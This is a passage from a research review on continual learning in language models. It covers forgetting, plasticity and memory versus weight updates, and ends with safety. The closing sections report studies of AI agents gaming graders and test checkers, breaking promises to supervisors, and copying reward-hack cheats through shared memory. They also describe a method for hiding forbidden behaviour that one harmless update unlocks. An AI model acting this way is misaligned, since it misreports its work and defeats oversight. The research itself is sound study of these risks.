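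*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests how imitation can do harm even when every example is correct. In its simple mathematical model, fitting the style of the examples also shifts the boundary between the answers the network treats as right and wrong.

But training settings explain much of the damage. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the general-knowledge experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised training then matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. When they taught a Qwen model to use tools, gentler settings lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points but left its score on the others 9.27 points higher. Chen's group had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model learned less. The difference may be due to the smaller batches, which allow more updates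 in the same number of passes through the data.

Imitation still did worse on questions from the American bar exam. With settings chosen to balance learning and forgetting, it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Joshi and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement in only one experimental setting. Their results undermine the idea that supervised training must cause forgetting, but also show that on-policy self-distillation works across a wider range of settings. That range would be valuable in a model that learns from its users every day, because engineers could not run 21 trial versions of each update, as Joshi's group did for each supervised task.

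Some of the lost ability may also be recoverable. Most of the losses in Joshi's experiments were on tasks that required the model to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Its multiple-choice scores were much steadier, so it may have kept knowledge that it no longer used well.

### Protecting weights and rehearsing old text

Another way to solve the two-task example is to leave w alone and raise v to 2. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, do something similar in a model with 1.3 billion weights. One of its layers contains a million memory slots, and each token uses only a small number of them. When new text arrives, the software gives each slot a score:

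score = share of the new text's lookups × log(1001 / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of batches that used the slot, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. If all of them did, the logarithm is zero, so the slot stays unchanged no matter how much the new text uses it. If only nine did, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment.

Lin's team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a different set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when ordinary training updated all the weights and by 71% with a LoRA adapter, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The choice of slots mattered, because updating every slot the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models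 and also reports minimal forgetting.

These experiments taught facts, and the method may work less well for teaching a new way of thinking. A habit like checking units probably uses slots that much ordinary text also uses, and the scoring rule is designed to leave those slots unchanged.

Replay protects the whole model, but developers may not have the original training data. Marek and colleagues used text generated by the model instead. They gave a small Llama model only the marker that begins a text, and it wrote articles, stories and code much like its training data. They then taught it Verilog, a chip design language, while penalising any change in its predictions on the text it had generated. This almost eliminated the forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead has the latest version of a model answer old prompts, and replays the answers that score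 well.

Replay could not prevent forgetting in a network that, like the one with only w, had no spare capacity. Marek's group trained such a network, with only six million weights, on 100 billion tokens, after which it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

### When learning itself slows down

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two kinds of image, then two different kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network. They countered this by repeatedly resetting a few of the least useful units, which gave the network fresh units to learn with.

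Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models. They trained models of eight sizes on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

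At first, the other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though the changes were small. The smallest models declined after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The researchers estimated that doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating from models with at most 314 million weights, they estimated that a model with a billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about nine trillion.

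The decline also appeared in three small models that learned all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task were not its only cause. In one of the other models, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But a smaller model lost more plasticity without a continuing rise in inactive units, and the cause remains unclear.

### Is forgetting still the main obstacle?

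Shenfeld's group calls forgetting a central challenge for models meant to keep learning, and Lin's group calls it a major obstacle. Andrew Lampinen, who helped revise the theory of complementary learning systems, thinks the field has concentrated on the wrong problem. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that researchers formed their view of forgetting from small networks. Large language models are trained in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Even when performance drops, the earlier layers often keep the old information, and retraining the last layers can restore the ability.

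*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why size helps networks keep old skills. The researchers showed networks a rare task, withheld it for up to 1,280 training steps, and then showed it again. Narrow networks learned a little each time and lost it during the gap, whereas wide ones kept it and built on it. A large network can learn the common tasks so well that they produce only weak updates, which don't overwrite what it learned about the rare task. Among language models with four million to four billion weights, only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

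Model size did not help in every experiment. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised chemistry training on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Ordinary training also succeeds partly because engineers mix different tasks together and return to an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong.

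Updates from individual users would lack much of that support. One person's corrections are few and narrow, and they arrive in whatever order they come up at work. Lampinen is probably right that forgetting no longer prevents developers from adding skills to a large model in a planned training run. But forgetting could still be the main obstacle for a private copy that learns from one programmer for years, because no one has shown that small losses stay small over so many updates.

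Lampinen considers it harder to make each lesson help with the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may then understand some of the earlier ones better. Language models can often learn a new task well within their context, but there is no general method for keeping what they learned once that context ends. Lampinen sees two ways forward. One is to combine notes, retrieval of past experience, and distillation into the weights. The other is to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in weights.

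Protecting old skills can work against this kind of progress. In the two-task example, B had a head start because it shared a weight with A. If each question had its own weight, training on B could not have harmed A, but B would have started from zero. A student who has learned to check units in physics should find the same check easier to learn in chemistry. A model that stored every lesson separately might keep both habits perfectly and still take as long to learn the second as the first.

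## Written notes and stored experience compared with weight updates

Many agents with fixed weights keep their lessons in text files and read them when needed. Training cannot overwrite lessons stored this way, which avoids one kind of forgetting. Reading a lesson may be less effective than training it into the weights, though, and during 2026 several groups compared the two on the same tasks.

### Files, skills and past attempts

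The simplest store is an instruction file, which the software puts into the context window at the start of every session. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a short file called Claude.md that its author, a programmer, keeps for each new agent to read. The file points to longer documentation on disk, which the agent can search when a task requires it. A short file might contain "check the units", while the documentation lists which of a company's sensors report in feet.

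A skill file holds a procedure. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved successful procedures as code it could run again. Reflexion, from the same year, had an agent comment on its failed attempt and read the comment before trying again. ReasoningBank, a later system, draws general strategies from both successes and failures.

When a store is too large to read in full, the software compares the present situation with the stored entries, by shared words or similar meaning, and copies only the few best matches into the context. A note about units that an agent filed under "physics homework" will not help with a chemistry problem unless the search finds it.

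### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether the feedback an agent gets at work is enough to fill such a store. Their employer makes Spark, the memory system they tested. The agent handled requests from bank customers, played by another language model, and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the right state. Each of the 97 tasks came up four times, and the agent tried them all once before repeating any.

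In the baseline condition, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. In the "experience" condition, it received a success or failure signal after each attempt. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations. After a failure without a correction, it could record only what to avoid.

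| Model | What it could learn from | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Rules written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
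| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rules written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

The verdict is the closest thing here to a plain reward. Kwon's group found that language models make little use of bare scores in their context. Here the agent first turned the verdict into a written lesson, which may be why it helped. Verdicts mainly helped the agent repeat its successes. When Mistral Large had solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts alone and 65% with corrections. But corrections helped it solve 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, compared with five for verdicts.

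An agent that is given the right actions and then repeats the same task might just be storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time and that each model benefited from rules the other had written, which suggests that the rules were more general than stored answers. However, the rules did not help with new tasks. By the time the agent first reached a late task, it had stored rules from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did in the baseline. The researchers think this is because the tasks have little in common. They ran each condition only once, and their feedback was always correct, unlike most feedback from customers.

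### Letting past rewards change the choice

An agent may fail to notice or follow a written rule. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses past rewards to influence the agent's choice directly, again with fixed weights.

After each attempt, a language model gives each of the agent's steps a reward for its contribution to the result. The software then calculates each step's return, G, by adding up the rewards from that step onward, giving later ones less weight. It stores G with the situation and the action.

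When the agent next has to choose, the software retrieves the most similar stored situations. Their average return, V, is what the agent can expect in a situation like this one. The average over only those cases in which the agent took action *a* is Q(a), and the difference is the action's advantage:

A(a) = Q(a) − V

Meanwhile, the model has proposed several actions and given each a score, z(a). The software adjusts each score:

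z′(a) = z(a) + A(a) / c

The constant c controls how strongly experience counts. Li and colleagues multiply by β, which equals 1/c, instead of dividing by c. Each action's probability is then exp(z′) divided by the sum of exp(z′) over all actions.

Suppose "check the units" and "start multiplying" have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. Checking has an advantage of 0.5, multiplying has an advantage of zero, and c is 0.5. The score for checking rises by 1, and its probability becomes e / (e + 1), or about 73%. If multiplying had done worse than average, with an advantage of −0.5, its score would fall by 1 and the probability of checking would reach 88%.

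This adjustment exactly optimizes the trade-off between choosing actions with a high advantage and staying close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. An action with no record sometimes gets a bonus. The bonus shrinks as similar memories accumulate, so the agent tries more new actions early on.

In one of Li's examples, the agent had to find customer reviews on a website for managing an online shop. The model gave the menu "Catalog" a score of 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70, but the reviews were under "Marketing". Memory lowered the score for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the score for "Marketing" to 1.40. If these had been the only two options, the probability of choosing the right menu would have risen from 45% to 73%.

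Li and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the fifth attempt at each task, the agent succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% without learning and 43.0% with transcripts of past attempts in its context. When the agent could retrieve memories only from other tasks, the method still raised success from 23.4% to 37.0% on a shopping site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code.

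The researchers also tested putting the same retrieved memories into the prompt instead of using them to change the scores. On the shop-management site, average success was 39.5% without learning, 48.4% with the memories in the prompt, and 52.3% with changed scores. Most of the gain therefore came from having access to relevant experience, and changing the scores added less.

### How close this is to reinforced gating

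The formula is much like the one for the student's gate, since a good record raises an action's score just as reward raised w. The language model proposes actions, as the cortex does in Herd's account, and the store of past returns shifts the choice among them, as the striatum does. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning therefore cannot select an action that the model would never propose.

But the agent in these tests chose clicks and typed commands, not steps in its reasoning. The same method could in principle select thoughts if the software could tell when two lines of reasoning had reached a similar point. That is harder than recognising a web page, and Li and colleagues say their method is less suited to situations that are hard to describe in text, such as a chess position. A brain does not run a separate search, because a similar signal will pass through the changed synapse next time.

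The method also relies on another language model to decide which steps deserve credit. If that model credits the wrong step, the mistake will bias later choices, as misplaced credit does in brains.

Without its store, the agent goes back to exactly what it was before, so whether it has acquired a habit depends on whether the store counts as part of the agent. If it does, the method comes closer than ordinary notes to changing which steps the system selects. But it doesn't change which steps the system proposes, however much experience the agent gathers. A student who checks units for years, by contrast, can come to think of better checks, because the cortex also learns.

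### Full records and edited notes

Notes are useful only if they keep the right information. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory on six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In each, an agent solves a series of problems that share hidden patterns. One series has 40 questions about a database that has obscure table names and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. Halfway through, some of the tables and columns change, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

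To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each agent with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scored 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it would have a gain of 25%. The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept an edited notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its history, 7.8% with a notepad, and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons.

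Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results mostly support this, but Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories at each step, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, at least as large as the gain from the full history. Each series had only tens of problems, whereas an agent with years of experience could not keep all of it in context. The agents also often held on to wrong early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. *MemoryBench* (2025), which used a language model to simulate users' feedback, likewise found that existing memory systems made poor use of that feedback.

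### Prompts can forget too

The benchmark did not include weight updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two left the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE adds and removes entries in its playbook. Of the other six, some used imitation, self-distillation or reinforcement, and the rest compressed text into a small component or temporary weight changes.

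In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised its accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. GEPA had replaced the instructions that made the model good at finance, while the weights had stayed the same. Someone could presumably restore the old prompt, but an agent working alone would have to know which prompt suited which job. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

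The next test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the changed facts best, scoring 0.24 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well an answer matches the correct one, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse this time, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1, learned some of the new facts without a comparable loss on the unchanged ones.

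The ranking changed again when the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the following 30 days. The researchers trained it on each year from 2015 to 2020 in turn. GRPO and both prompt methods got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT's accuracy on years it had not yet seen rose to about 62%. Few unseen years remained by then, so one unusual year could account for much of that rise.

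Notes did better when the kind of work stayed the same. In a simulated version of Gmail, agents attempted chains of actions in which each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Qwen-32B completed 32.4% of three-step chains on its own and 46.5% with an ACE playbook. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed none until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successes; then it completed 40%. Few agents of any kind completed ten-step chains.

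Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt methods fit each stage quickly but do badly on later ones. Their first three tests support this, but part of the problem is that the optimiser used only the current stage, with nothing in place to preserve performance on the others. A system that kept separate notes for finance and biology might have lost much less.

### Context and weights on the same tasks

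A later study, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), tested both kinds of learning, separately and together, as an agent worked through related tasks. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, where it fixed problems in a code repository, managed files through apps, measured temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and repaired faulty database queries. The researchers scored 16 attempts at each task before the agent learned anything from it, so a higher score meant earlier tasks had helped. They repeated each series in five different orders.

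For learning in context, the software kept transcripts of the agent's attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. For learning in weights, it trained a small adapter with GRPO or SDPO. SDPO is a self-distillation method whose teacher is given a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The table gives success rates in percent, and its in-context results use only transcripts of successful attempts.

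| What the agent learned with | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Transcripts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Transcripts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

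Transcripts alone added over 20 points, much more than either kind of training alone. Adding GRPO raised the mean by another 2.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between task orders. GRPO had a clearer benefit when the software also kept failed attempts and stopped adding transcripts once the space was full. It then raised success from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

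Transcripts also led the agent to search the code less, almost stop looking up how the apps worked, and finish sooner. This saved effort when the agent already knew the answer, but it also began to skip checks that each new task still needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first.

One task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with transcripts alone, the agent asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without checking. In one attempt with both transcripts and GRPO, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back the three requests before finishing. All 16 attempts with both methods succeeded, compared with ten with transcripts alone.

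In all four environments, adding GRPO brought back more of this checking, while the agent still avoided most of the unnecessary lookups. One would expect this from reinforcement, because a transcript shows a procedure that worked once, whereas GRPO strengthens checking if the better attempts did more of it. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they did not show the checks caused the extra successes. In one database task, agents that ran a query first failed as often as those that did not, because the test required the rows in an order the instructions had not specified.

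The researchers then removed either the weight changes or the transcripts from the finished agents. On code tasks it had seen before, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only its changed weights, and 23.6% with only its transcripts. The changed weights alone still helped in three of the four environments. In the app environment, the agent did worse than the original model with only its changed weights, but kept most of its ability with only its transcripts.

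In this study, GRPO learned from 32 attempts at each task, each starting in a fresh copy of the environment, whereas an agent that sends real payment requests gets only one attempt at each task.

### A task where weight updates won

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) allowed only one attempt per scenario during learning. Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as Qwen improved. The system stored each conversation and reused it for many small updates to an adapter while the agent kept working.

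After 100 scenarios, the model with past examples in its context followed the rules 24.1% of the time, slightly less than the 27.2% with no learning at all. Training with PPO, an older reinforcement method, raised the rate to 49.0%, and SDPO raised it to 75.2%. These figures include scenarios the model had trained on. On groups of scenarios it had not yet reached, SDPO averaged 61.2% and past examples averaged 28.3%.

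This is almost the reverse of Mirtaheri's result, where transcripts did best and SDPO alone did slightly worse than no learning. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An agent in an unfamiliar code repository lacks information that a transcript can supply. Fallah's agent already had the rules in front of it and needed to keep following them under pressure, so more text helped little. The training also differed, as Fallah's system could use a conversation in up to 50 updates, while Mirtaheri's version of SDPO made three updates per task. Nobody has yet run both methods on both sets of tasks, and both studies used small models.

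Neither approach seems reliable even for learning facts. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark based on news events, changes to software libraries and people's changing preferences. It tests whether a system can replace an outdated belief, combine a new fact with older knowledge, use the fact when a question only hints at it, and recognise what it does not know. Both retrieval-based and training-based methods showed systematic failures.

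### Are good notes enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and regular new models will be enough for most work. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then a better model may be available, which can take over the notes and shorten them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day and left the details in searchable files, it could continue for over a year.

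On this view, people need to change their synapses because their working memory is tiny, and a model with a large enough context window may not need equivalent changes to its weights. Notes have worked poorly so far because they are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will interpret a brief reminder. The essay proposes training this skill by rewarding a model when its notes help later copies on similar tasks and don't distract them on different ones.

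In the banking study, Mistral Large did better with the rules written by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own, and Sonnet also gained from Mistral's. A company that changes models can therefore probably keep much of what its old agents learned. Its staff can also read and correct notes, which they cannot easily do with weights.

The main objection is that notes give a policy information without changing it. They work better for facts about a workplace than for skills that are hard to put into words, and Byrnes doubts that any number of notes could replace years of learning in the weights. The essay accepts part of this objection, since it predicts real gains in intelligence only when the next model arrives.

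*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) offers some evidence for the objection. It tested 17 models on whether experience became automatic behaviour, and none scored above 66% overall. The models did far better at acquiring a preference (75.0%) than at learning to hold back a response (17.6%), the function of NoGo cells in PBWM.

For much office work, the missing knowledge is where things are and how a particular company does them. Notes already help a good deal with that, and better models will probably write better ones. Notes are a weaker substitute for weight updates when the job depends on a habit, such as checking a payment before sending it or following a rule when a customer pushes back. Writing "always check" at the top of the file may not be enough, since Fallah's agent usually broke its rules even though it had them in view.

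The essay also argues that notes and new models together would become equivalent to continual learning if developers released a new model every day or every hour. That holds only if each new model learns from its predecessor's work. If developers train it on other material, a user's corrections still reach it only as notes, however often the model changes.

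## Effects on goals and on safety testing

The rule that strengthens a student's good habit of checking units would strengthen a bad habit just as readily if reward followed it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the LessWrong post introduced earlier, gives examples from ordinary jobs. People who earn more by billing more hours may become less truthful about their time, and a career in sales can make someone better at manipulating others. Neither change requires a decision. If the gating account is right, the rewarded thought only has to come to mind a little more readily each time, until padding the timesheet feels normal.

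The post belongs to the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. They argue that the goals of AI agents that learn during use could shift in a similar way. A "goal" here means a result that a system's choices tend to bring about across many situations, whether or not the system has anything like a desire. The shift could come from training data that developers did not choose, from the agent's own reflection, or from memories that agents share.

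### Training data that developers did not choose

Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add ones that reward honesty. Once a model learns on the job, most of its training data comes from its users' work, and by default nobody selects that data with safety in mind. The post cites the homework experiment in *OpenClaw-RL*, where a simulated student preferred answers that did not look AI-written. An agent that learns this preference gets better at helping someone hide that an AI wrote their homework.

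The danger depends on how far the agent can change and whether people can see what has changed. Only unbounded updates, as defined earlier, can take the agent arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint. Updates are readable if a person can tell from them what the agent has learned. A person can find and delete a note with the instruction "agree when the customer pushes back", but not the same lesson spread over billions of weights. Developers could keep a small adapter close to the original model without being able to read it, while a growing file of notes can stay readable even if it takes the agent far from its tested behaviour. Subramani and colleagues consider the risks much worse when updates are both unbounded and unreadable.

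### Learning what the grader wants

Besides specific bad habits, reinforcement might also teach a model a general strategy of working out what the scoring system rewards and then doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the scores reward what they intend. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

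Researchers took checkpoints that had no safety training from the reinforcement run that built up the abilities of OpenAI's o3. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

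An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time. When honesty seemed to earn a high score, the late checkpoint was therefore more honest than the early one, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task done. This copy would have done very well on a test of honesty, but its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

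To check whether later checkpoints were simply easier to influence, the team set four authorities (the grader, users, company leaders and EU law) against one another in pairs on neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models sided increasingly with the grader against the other three, while their choices between those three changed much less. Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more than their original versions did. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in the other it rose only from 2 to 15.

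This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and a released model has also had safety training. Applying it to learning after release is a further extrapolation. If a company kept reinforcing a model on users' reactions, the grader would be the software that turns those reactions into scores, and a tendency to seek high scores from it could keep growing. Composer's reward hacks show that a model in use can find flaws in such scoring, but they don't show that Composer had any beliefs about its grader.

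Cheating on one task can also affect behaviour on others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic study in which models that discovered reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tasks.

### Goals that change through reflection

An agent's goals could also change without any reward. An agent that reasons about how to reach a goal will sometimes ask whether a step is worth taking, and it might also ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. It might do so when being helpful conflicts with being honest, or when its instructions don't cover a situation. Developers may also encourage this questioning. For example, Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse the values described there after careful reflection.

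A new view of the world can change values too. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is only psychological continuity, and argued that it therefore makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. An AI agent might make a similar inference and change its values in ways people would not welcome.

The researcher Richard Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler one. Utilitarians, for example, replace many everyday moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. That aim can lead someone to care about animals, but an extreme version could lead them to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

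An agent with a lasting memory could save such conclusions and start from them next time. If it shared the memory with other agents, they could do the same. This part of the case is supported by argument rather than experiment, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some goals might spread through shared memory better than others. An agent that wants influence over the future has a reason to pass that goal on to later agents, while an agent that only wants to finish a spreadsheet does not. So far, the evidence covers only the spread of ways to cheat, which are simpler than goals.

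The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the result. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. Within hours, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

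*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports controlled experiments on this kind of spread in fixed-weight models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

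Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Seeing a rejected cheat thus made agents more likely to use it, much as the model in Kwon's study copied its own low-scoring attempts. But agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. The second explanation would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

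A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, although fixed weights may limit how long the change lasts. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. If developers had trained a model on all the accepted work, the cheats could have changed its weights.

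Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so training before release may be able to prevent the problem. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 when the record showed no verdict, but 82% still cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether one agent influenced another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up suggestions for cheating from a message board, but adds that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

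### Tests that go out of date

Safety tests may stop being valid if a model's weights change afterwards. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them have good reasons, it learns to give way.

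Such a change could be too slow for anyone to notice. Suppose a weight controls how often the assistant refuses dangerous requests, through the same formula as the student's gate. At a weight of 3, the assistant refuses 95% of them. If each day's update lowers the weight by 0.02, the refusal rate never falls by more than half a percentage point in a day, so each version behaves much like the one before. But the rate falls to 73% after 100 days and 50% after 150.

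Evaluators would notice the decline only if they compared the assistant with the version that originally passed. Oxford AIGI proposes using this kind of comparison to limit drift, with a new evaluation required whenever the model moves too far from its tested state. It also suggests logs of what the model has learned, a separate safety component that learning cannot alter, and continuous monitoring by regulators. None of these proposals is fully developed.

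Repeating the same tests would not be enough. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and that a model tested repeatedly may learn to pass those specific tests. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose instead to run a system through long simulated periods of use before release, pausing its learning at intervals to measure how it has changed. The results would be used to train a monitor to forecast how each released copy will change, and a circuit-breaker could pause or undo that copy's learning. This approach might fail if behaviour depends on tiny differences in experience, as weather does on tiny differences in the atmosphere.

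Pacchiardi's group wants such tests for today's models too, because context and stored notes already change how these models behave. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) likewise recommends testing the system as people will use it, with its actual memory settings and instructions. A test of Vaid's agents working alone would have missed most of the cheating.

### One harmless update after a passed test

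Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test, meaning one based only on a model's answers, can guarantee that the model won't react badly to its next update. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still respond very differently to training.

A network with two weights is enough to show why:

f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

Suppose one copy has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Each multiplies its input by both weights, so both always return the input unchanged, and we can't tell them apart by asking questions. If we train each for one step on an example where an input of 1 should give 2, with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, their answers to that input become different. In the first copy, both weights rise to 1.1 and the answer becomes 1.21. In the second, the weights become 10.01 and 1.1,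 and the answer becomes about 11.

A large network has far more possible weight settings that give the same answers but respond differently to training. Bakman and colleagues multiply one layer by a matrix A and the next by its inverse. The two matrices cancel out when the model answers, but they change how training updates its weights. By choosing A, they can make a single update on harmless data produce any forbidden answer they like, and a wider network can hide more such answers.

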